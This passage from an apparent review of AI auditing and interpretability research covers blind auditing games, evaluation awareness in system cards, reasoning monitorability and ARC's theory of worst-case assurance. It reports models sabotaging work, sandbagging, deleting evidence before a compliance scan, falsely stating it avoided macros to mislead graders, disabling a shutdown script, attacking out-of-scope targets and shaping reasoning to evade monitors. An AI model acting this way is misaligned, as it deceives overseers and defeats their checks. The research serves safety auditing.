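Planting a fault can also make it harder to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the results of interpretability tools depend strongly on how researchers trained the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) investigated why in *How to train your model organism*. They retrained 80 of Pando's models with a method that did less damage to the models' general abilities. The logit lens improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most, and the pattern was similar across 19 of the Lottery's models.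 These are correlations, but they suggest that a tool can fail in a test partly because planting the fault damaged the model.

### What the auditors know in advance

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses. The benchmark therefore measures whether the agent can name a fault that is there, but not how often it would report a fault in a sound model. Such false alarms matter a great deal if hidden faults are rare. If 10 models in 1,000 are faulty, an audit that catches 90% of faulty models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will flag 9 faulty models and 99 sound ones, so only about one flagged model in 12 has a fault.

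Two games included models without planted faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a researcher who read a selection of them correctly identified all five models within two hours. The tester's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because a few incriminating conversations were outnumbered by thousands of others. The audit relied on behaviour alone, and the saboteurs made no effort to hide, with one writing in its reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

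*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the other game, in which the red team tried to stop the blue team from identifying models that deliberately do badly on tests of ability. The red team gave the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team. The blue team misjudged most of the models and accused harmless ones. Probes were more promising than black-box methods, but the odd habits caused false alarms with probes too.

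### What a harder test would need

Auditing games are the closest available proxy for the long-term question, because the fault is partly concealed but somebody knows what it is. They are already good at exposing weak tools. If a method can't find a planted fault in a model that merely denies it, there is little reason to trust that method on a system that hides its faults on purpose.

Success in these tests is harder to interpret, because the models have learned only not to confess. When researchers had Anthropic's 2025 model write both sides of a conversation, it was much less secretive in the user's role, which its training against confession hadn't covered. A system that understood why it was hiding something might keep the secret in both roles.

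Treutlein and colleagues propose saboteur models that disguise bad work as honest error, hide their aims, and behave well when they recognise an audit. Cywiński and colleagues add that secrets that develop over several stages of training may be spread more widely through the network than those planted in one. A harder game should also include models without faults, with their number hidden from the auditors, leave out documents that describe the fault, and require the auditors to choose their layers and grading rules in advance.

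The red team would also have to train the model against the white-box tools, because training it not to reveal the fault in conversation changes what it writes but doesn't directly train it to hide the fault in its activations.

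## Developers' reports on audits and incidents

When a developer audits a model it is about to release, nobody knows beforehand what is wrong with it, whereas in a blind test somebody does. There may therefore be no way to confirm what the audit finds. Published accounts of these audits show that methods that examine a model's internals can be useful on commercial models, but not how often the methods are right.

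### Why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model, includes a test of 100 invented situations in which an AI agent could benefit from doing something wrong, such as falsifying sales figures so that its company doesn't replace it. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The situations also closely resembled ones that Anthropic had used in training. Both facts weaken the perfect score as evidence that the model would behave well outside the test.

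To find out what had changed during training, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. Several features for fake or fictional content were among those whose activity rose most on the tests of misbehaviour, while feature activity hardly changed on ordinary documents. In the 100 situations, the researchers measured the features on the prompt alone, before the model had written anything, so the activity wasn't just a reaction to a suspicion the model had already put into words.

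The researchers also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. At each step, they computed a new score for every possible next token:

amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

With α at 1, a word that scores 3 in the new model and 1 in the old one gets an amplified score of 5. The amplified model described the situations as tests more often, and often earlier in its answer. In one case it did so where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned a test, which suggests that the ordinary model was already inclined to call it a test.

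### Subtracting the suspicion

The researchers then picked 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one of these four, they ran the model on "The following is a fictional scenario" and on the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional", then subtracted the second activation from the first. Another pair contrasted an assistant being tested with one having a conversation.

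Subtracting any of the 14 directions made the model write about being tested much less often. Subtracting the strongest ones raised the rate of misbehaviour to 8–9%, while subtracting most of them raised it to between 1% and 5% or left it at zero.

In one situation, an AI assistant has been passing its company's proprietary techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. In this role, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When researchers subtracted the testing direction, it deleted them. Its usual refusal may therefore have depended partly on an unstated internal representation of being tested.

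As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. This reduced talk of tests less than subtracting the chosen features did, and it caused no misbehaviour, so the results for the chosen features weren't simply due to disturbing the model. According to Google DeepMind's team, the most effective direction was one of those derived from contrasting prompts. The control is less convincing for these directions because their strengths were not matched to those of the random features.

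The 8–9% is the most misbehaviour that any of these directions produced on this test. Because it is the highest of 14 results, luck probably contributed to it, and the researchers had adjusted the strengths by hand to get the largest effects they could without garbling the output. It doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use.

The subtraction may also have impaired the model's judgement. It wrote no reasoning about deleting the files, though unsteered models usually write some when they misbehave in these situations. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that the directions represented both awareness of tests and ethical behaviour, but considered this less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad conduct.

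The effect was weaker on two other tests.

| Test | Answers that mention a test | Misbehaviour | Misbehaviour after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented situations | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40% of the research sabotage cases. Sonnet 4.5 did far better, even with its awareness of tests suppressed. The early version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to this suppression and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. Later training therefore seems to have improved the model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

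The researchers also examined the features without changing them. In 1,000 answers from the early version, the features only weakly predicted which answers involved misbehaviour. Awareness of tests, at least as measured by these features, therefore explains a small part of the variation in misbehaviour.

The model need not be deceiving anyone, since, as Anthropic points out, recognising a test might simply remind it of its principles. Either way, it may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). The internal experiments went further and gave a rough idea of the size of the effect, but the model usually announced its suspicions, which made it much easier to study than one trying to hide them.

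### What the Opus 4.6 audit found

By the time of its Claude Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic could also use natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five cases, each involving a different language. One was the Russian reply to an English prompt, which Anthropic traced to faulty training examples. In all five, the NLA explanations named the language of the reply well before the model used it and almost never named any other foreign language. In the Russian case, they named Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

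The case of the rigged tool is harder to judge. Claude gave the answer it had worked out itself and didn't mention that the tool's answer was different. The NLA's explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive. The attribution graph traces where the answer came from but doesn't settle what the model intended. The absence of earlier references to deception is weak evidence that the model had no such plan, since an NLA can miss things.

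NLAs also revealed a possible motive in an audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA's explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model had not written that it intended to mislead anyone. Anyone could have caught the false statement by comparing the line with the rest of the code, but the motive came only from the NLA and is the hardest part to check.

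### Measuring suspicion that a model doesn't state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspects a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA explain the activation at each one. Another model then checked the explanations for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test, and one such explanation was enough to flag the transcript. The checker agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand.

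| Transcripts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions during coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool | 4% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai, from users who allowed training on them | under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model never said it suspected a test. The 4% for Claude Code is two transcripts out of 50, both of them conversations about designing tests. The researchers treated that rate as rough background noise. Of the 16 tests they examined, ten had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.

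These percentages depend heavily on the rule for flagging a transcript. If the 50 tokens were independent, a rate of 0.6% per explanation would flag 26% of transcripts, because 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ is about 0.26. With ten tokens per transcript, the same rate would flag only 6%. The 26% therefore doesn't mean that the model was 26% sure of being tested, or that it was sure 26% of the time. The researchers recommend using the figures only to compare tests or conditions.

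These comparisons came out as the researchers expected. On six tests, adding a direction for test awareness to the model's activations raised the NLA's rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to sound more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The rates fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

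The NLA did poorly in one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected awareness. Part of the reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even the explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it, so an NLA can presumably miss unwritten suspicions too.

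The high figure for SWE-bench Verified may also be less worrying than it looks. Some of the explanations named the benchmark, so the model may have recognised a familiar kind of coding problem without suspecting that anyone was testing its conduct.

Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude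 Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is fair, because a test score is misleading only to the extent that the model would have acted differently without the suspicion. Anthropic's experiments on Sonnet 4.5 were an attempt to measure exactly that.

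### Written reasoning reveals less

Developers can often learn why a model did something by reading its written reasoning, as Google DeepMind did when Gemini disabled the shutdown script. This method became less dependable in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor can learn substantially less from the model's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The main cause is that Astra's reasoning is shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, the gap between the two models largely closed on several tests but remained on others. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its reasoning seemed unrelated to the change.

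Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggesting that the tasks it can handle this way may have become about ten times longer. Lindsey has described a similar improvement in Claude Mythos 5.2. When a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, a monitor can see only its actions. That may be enough to catch a model deleting a database, but it wouldn't be enough to distinguish deliberately poor safety research from an honest failure.

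Astra is also much better than GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its reasoning looks like. OpenAI gave the models ordinary problems with an odd instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lower-case letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, Astra had to name an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still gave the right answer.

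OpenAI treats this ability as an early warning, since a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also do so to avoid being caught. However, it found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. Astra could probably answer the question about the masked man from memory.

Astra nevertheless behaved better than its predecessor, Sol, in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had each model produce the next turn, with another model simulating the software tools. Astra's actions received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol's received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

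To check whether this explained the improvement, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. This is reassuring, but less so than for an earlier model, because the check relies on written reasoning and Astra leaves more out of it. Measuring awareness from the activations, as was done for Opus 4.6, could show whether unwritten awareness accounts for some of the difference.

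In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the results make it important to develop auditing techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. It is investigating alternatives, including monitors that read activations. It also says it won't accept a further decline beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

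### When a model thinks a real system is fake

Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. A similar belief may have made models behave worse in earlier security incidents. UK AISI, whose findings appear in the Astra system card, notes that models from companies other than OpenAI wrongly stated during these incidents that parts of their environment were simulated, and then took actions outside their permitted scope.

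UK AISI built a simulation to see how Astra would behave in a comparable position. The model had to solve a difficult cybersecurity challenge, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, though no real system was within reach. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went after targets outside the challenge. Its actions included inventing identities to deceive software developers and trying to get malicious code into their project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

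Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. But a model that mistakes real targets for fake ones can do real damage.

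A model's written reasoning can't establish whether it attacks targets because it believes they are fake, since it may write that they are fake but attack them for other reasons. Researchers could investigate this with the method Anthropic used on Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a direction for "this is simulated" and checking whether the attacks stop. If they did, and subtracting random directions had no such effect, the belief would probably be one of the causes.

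So far, OpenAI relies mainly on other safeguards. After some of its earlier models misbehaved severely in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI introduced stricter controls on training and testing. It now requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before staff can use them, and it monitors all of the models' use of software tools. The monitors read a model's inputs, reasoning and actions, as well as the tools' responses, but not its activations. They therefore depend partly on written reasoning, which has become less informative.

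### Who can check the findings

Developers audit their own models and decide what to publish. They do publish some unwelcome results. Anthropic reported that a perfect safety score was partly due to the model recognising the test, and OpenAI reported that its new model was harder to monitor than the old one. But each company also had a product to release, and an inconclusive investigation makes a poor case study. If a team tried NLAs on 40 strange behaviours and described only the four it could explain, readers would not know about the other 36.

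Outside testers provide some protection, though mostly by studying behaviour. Apollo had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days, and could see its written reasoning for two of them. At one setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned.

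Outsiders without access to the models' activations can't check the white-box findings and can only assess how well the developers document their work. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* does this by comparing Anthropic's transparency with the company's earlier practice and with that of OpenAI and Google, but it doesn't evaluate the models themselves.

Even full access wouldn't reveal what an audit had missed. The faulty training data behind the language switching was discovered because somebody noticed a reply in Russian. If the fault had produced no strange behaviour during testing, the auditors would have had no reason to run an NLA on that transcript.

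### How far Anthropic relies on white-box methods

Anthropic uses methods that examine a model's internals as one part of an audit. After its work on Sonnet 4.5, it recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of testing before release. But it warned that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about its behaviour in the real world, so it also wants to observe models acting normally in fully realistic situations.

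NLAs haven't removed this limit. Anthropic considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. They are better suited to examining cases already flagged as suspicious by other means.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges it "very unlikely" that its models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four arguments support this: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. White-box evidence is therefore at most part of the case. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If so, more than one of the four arguments would be weaker, because the earlier models may have recognised their tests too.

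## Theory of what worst-case assurance would require

Developers would like to be able to claim that a model contains nothing dangerous. Some researchers study what would justify that claim, rather than auditing particular models. They have a fairly clear account of what is needed and some exact results on very simple networks, but no method that works on the models people use.

### Hubinger's eight levels

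In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger ranked interpretability goals by difficulty. *Best-case* transparency means understanding a chosen part of a model, and *worst-case* transparency means being able to tell whether a property exists anywhere in it.

A tool may explain only the finished model, or also how training produced it. It may also be *robust to training*, meaning that its result stays true even if developers train the model until the tool gives the result they want. The tool that looks for an interest in gold coins is not robust if this training can leave the interest in place but undetected.

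Hubinger calls a model *deceptive* if it behaves well because it understands that it is in training and is playing along. Being able to lie is not enough to make a model deceptive in this sense. The numbers in the table are Hubinger's levels.

| | Inspect the finished model | Understand how training produced it | Stay accurate when developers train against the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen parts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
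| Whole model, if it isn't deceptive | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Whole model, even if it is deceptive | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The last row has no separate level for inspection because Hubinger suspects that researchers can understand a deceptive model only by watching it develop. They might then see it planning to evade them before it has learned how to.

Blind tests with planted faults are attempts at level 4. Hubinger recommended them because they make auditors consider the whole model. But tools at levels 4 and 5 work reliably only on models that aren't deceptive, and someone with only those tools can't tell which models are deceptive.

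Hubinger puts deceptive models at the top because they are harder opponents than training is. At level 6 the opponent is gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps. It has direct access to every weight and uses far more computing power than running the model does. But each step is simple and local, so researchers could in principle check whether a change had removed a fault or only exploited a weakness in the tool.

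A deceptive model could plan ahead, for example by storing an instruction to itself to behave well until something very strange happens, and only then reconsider. Until then, an interpretability tool would find little deceptive thinking. The model could do this without knowing how its activations encode its thoughts. Hubinger compares this to fooling a lie detector, and guesses that people could learn to fool even one that used a brain scanner. This is an argument from analogy, and Hubinger presents the whole ranking as a personal best guess.

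Level 6 might be enough if developers could stop deception from starting. If a model has to plan far ahead before it can deceive its trainers, developers could use a level 6 tool to keep it from ever planning that far. The approach fails if a model can become deceptive in another way. For example, Hubinger mentions that a model that plans only a short way ahead might still cooperate with later versions of itself. In 2022, Hubinger considered progress on even level 3 "essentially nonexistent".

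### Proving how accurate a model is

A mathematical proof can cover every input, including ones nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by checking them all. With 20 numbers instead of four, there would be about 10³⁶ inputs, too many to check.

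The models attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by 3.44. The hardest lists are ones like 20, 19, 19, 19, where the 20 receives 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53%, of the attention, so the model outputs 20 by a narrow margin.

Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by showing that a model is right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. For 5, 17, 40, 12, the simpler lists include 5, 5, 40, 12 and 17, 17, 40, 12. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of tokens instead of the fourth power. They made even shorter proofs by treating all numbers much smaller than the largest together and replacing a large table of attention scores with its dominant pattern. For whatever these proofs leave out, they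 assumed the values that would hurt accuracy most.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the rest of the explanation too | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The models' real accuracy is 99.92% in every row. Checking only the simpler lists takes about 4 million times less arithmetic and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The shortest proofs lower it much more, and some of the 102 versions guarantee almost nothing.

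The guarantee also measures the quality of the explanation. The explanation was more accurate for models whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern, and proofs of the same length tended to give stronger guarantees for those models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of how a network works.

But a guarantee of 95.31% accuracy still allows errors on about 787,000 of the possible lists. To rule out a rare disaster, a proof would have to allow no exceptions, and it would need an exact definition of the disaster. "Deceives the user" is harder to define than "fails to output the largest number".

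The main obstacle to extending such guarantees to larger models is that small errors add up. Gross and colleagues found that the error was small when they approximated the attention table as a whole. But when they approximated each of the matrices that produce it, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

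For example, suppose 100 parts of a network each add an error of either 0.01 or −0.01, and the right answer leads by 0.5. If the signs are independent, the total error is usually around 0.1, and it will overturn the answer less than one time in a million. But a proof has to allow for a total error of 1 unless someone can show why the errors don't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. They suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens, which is how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), one of their funders, approaches the problem.

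### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

Mathematicians often estimate things they can't prove by treating two events as independent unless they know of a connection. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose turning this habit into a formal method, and use pairs of primes as an example.

Around 22,000, about one number in ten is prime. If x and x + 2 were independent, the probability that both are prime would be 1/10 × 1/10, or 1%. But if x is prime, it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. The corrected estimate is 1/10 × 2/10, or 2%. Accounting for other connections, such as the effect of divisibility by 3, lowers it to about 1.3%. The first correction was valid, but on its own it made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues don't expect any method to completely avoid valid corrections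 that make an estimate worse.

An estimate can also be entirely wrong. For x and x + 1, the same starting assumption gives 1%, but the true figure is zero because one of the two numbers is always even. The mistake can't be detected from the 1% alone. A later discovery like this can't overturn a correct proof, so *heuristic arguments*, as ARC calls them, offer weaker assurance than proofs, but they don't have to rule out every possible connection.

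To apply the idea to networks, ARC wants a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a question and a set of arguments and returns its best guess. Christiano and colleagues listed six properties it should have, such as accepting valid proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its guesses were 10% too high, it should already have lowered them.

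### Estimating failures too rare to sample

ARC wants such estimators for disasters too rare to show up in tests, since these could become much more common when circumstances change.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but it might notice an implausible detail, such as the wrong president. ARC would instead randomise the details that testers can't get right and study the model's internals to see what it would do if those details were right.

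Suppose the model misbehaves when three neurons are active together, each responding to a different sign of the date. If each is active on one input in 1,000, researchers who assume the neurons are independent would estimate the probability of misbehavior at one in a billion. If they then notice that two of the neurons always activate together, they can raise the estimate to one in a million without finding an input that activates all three.

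Hilton's team tested early methods on trained transformers with one to four layers and about a million parameters. They counted it as a "catastrophe" when the model's top prediction was a particular rare word, such as "tree". The true probabilities of these events ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model.

The best white-box method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than *importance sampling*, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects for the change. For example, if sampling from different inputs makes every input that produces "tree" 100 times more likely, each occurrence counts as one hundredth. The comparison is weak evidence about what a deeper analysis could do, because the white-box method used only the model's last layer and importance sampling used gradients, which also depend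 on the weights.

ARC then turned to simpler networks and a more general conjecture, which *ARC progress update* states formally. The conjecture is that, for any type of network, some *mechanistic* estimator can match the accuracy of sampling using the same amount of computation, if it is also given a short explanation of the network's structure.

"Mechanistic" has no precise definition yet, but Winer says the main rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. Suppose we want to estimate what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, and we find that 60 of 100 random numbers do. Sampling gives 60%. A mechanistic estimator that starts at one half would treat those 100 numbers as known and keep its estimate of one half for the rest. The rule is strict because training selects for good behaviour on the training inputs, and that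 behaviour may not extend to other inputs.

### ARC's results in 2026

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved a version of the conjecture for networks with random weights. The task is to use only a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs.

The method works out the distribution of activations one layer at a time. It tracks each neuron's average activation, how pairs of neurons vary together and, for more accuracy, how groups of three or four vary together. For example, if a neuron's total input follows a standard normal distribution, its average activation after negative values are set to zero is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An estimate from a hundred random samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

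For layers of n neurons and a typical error of ε, the computation grows as follows:

sampling: n²/ε²

ARC's best method: n/ε²

This holds for a fixed number of layers, sufficiently wide networks and a small enough ε. Tests on networks with 256 neurons per layer compared the method with sampling, using the same amount of arithmetic for each. The method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

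The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, their method had a typical error of under 30% and used about as much arithmetic as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would miss such an event 99% of the time.

Existing estimators still "break down as the depth grows", so ARC and AIcrowd, which runs machine learning contests, offered $100,000 in prizes for better ones. The contest's final phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. ARC has also extended its approach to other random calculations in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*.

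A bigger limitation is that a random network hasn't learned anything. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, which has yet to be extended to trained networks. Training makes particular combinations of neurons important, and the estimator would need advice about which combinations to track, updated after every training step. Winer says ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In AlgZoo, ARC couldn't fully explain a trained network with only 432 parameters.

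Real inputs are a further difficulty, because nobody has a formula that describes the questions people ask a chatbot. Winer is willing to learn about these inputs from samples because, although training may have selected the model to look good to its developers, no similar process has selected the inputs to mislead them.

### Why ARC wants to watch training

Even a very good estimator might fail on a trained network whose structure is hidden. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Winer says that if a network's weights were scrambled this way, ordinary analysis would be hopeless in the worst case. To avoid this problem, ARC proposes recording new structure as training adds it.

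Hubinger reached a similar conclusion about deceptive models by a different argument. If both arguments are right, a developer who downloads a finished model can't get the strongest kind of assurance about it, however good the tools are. But nobody has shown that ordinary training produces weights scrambled this thoroughly, so the cryptographic argument establishes only that such weights are possible.

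### Whether an output has the usual cause

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* would check individual outputs for unusual causes. Suppose a coding model normally reports that all tests pass because its program works, but once reports this because it has edited the tests. Although the two reports are identical, a detector able to identify the usual cause could flag the second.

Winer thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. But nobody has stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and Winer can't say how it would work. ARC has mostly put it aside while it studies why models do well. The idea also depends on the usual cause being a good one. If a model was already deceiving its developers throughout training, deception would be the usual cause, and the detector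 wouldn't flag it.

| Line of theory | What success would establish | Largest network so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tools at Hubinger's level 8 | Developers can find deception in any model and train it away | None |
| Compact proofs | A guaranteed minimum score on a precisely defined task | In Gross and colleagues' main tests, a trained one-layer transformer with about 8,300 weights |
| Estimation without sampling | A good estimate of how often a model fails, including in ways nobody has seen | In ARC's tests, random networks with up to 12 hidden layers of 256 neurons; for the last-layer method, trained transformers with about a million parameters |
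| Mechanistic anomaly detection | A warning when a good-looking output has an unusual cause | None, because it has no precise definition |

Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, estimates in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan depends on everything a computation does having a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. It also depends on the explanation not being much harder to find than the behaviour was, which Christiano gives less than even odds. Gradient descent already finds behaviours that no person could design, so ARC hopes a similar search could find the explanations.

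A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an earlier account of the agenda, thought heuristic arguments were useful but saw no results that justified building the whole plan on them. The 2026 results partly address this concern by showing that reasoning from weights can beat sampling, though not yet for any network that has learned something.

### Whether an explanation can be shorter than the network

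*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any circuit is an explanation of itself under the paper's formal definition. An explanation is useful only if it is shorter or easier to work with than the circuit, and a network that has stored millions of facts may not have a short explanation.

In their work on compact proofs, for example, Gross and colleagues counted how many numbers are still needed to fully describe a small model's behaviour once an explanation of it is accepted. Listing the model's outputs takes about 2³⁰ numbers, or a billion. The explanations reduced this to between about 4,000 and 16,000, but the network itself has only about 8,300 weights.

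One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to justify everything, since no argument could derive facts such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* suggests that an explanation could take such facts as given to the extent that training does. The explanation would still be long, but in ARC's plan only a program would have to read it.

Winer responds by looking for a compressed description. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, can be described very briefly by the rules, the training procedure and a random seed. Using this description requires repeating the training, so Winer suggests a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to run. This approach works less well for a language model, because the shortest description would also have to include the training text, which can take up more space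 than the model.

Some of a network's detail may also be noise. A record of a million coin tosses has no short exact description, but calling it random captures everything important about it. An estimator could describe a network's structure and treat the rest as random, much as independence kept the 100 small errors from adding up. But a deliberately hidden trigger could also look like noise, and the estimator would then be wrong about the behaviour it was meant to catch, unless someone had seen the trigger form during training.

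### When several explanations fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the field's usual tests identify a single explanation. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either is true.

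The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time. These had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total. The researchers also started from candidate algorithms instead of circuits. They tried only two and found 159 ways to match them to the network's activations, with perfect matches for both.

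Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

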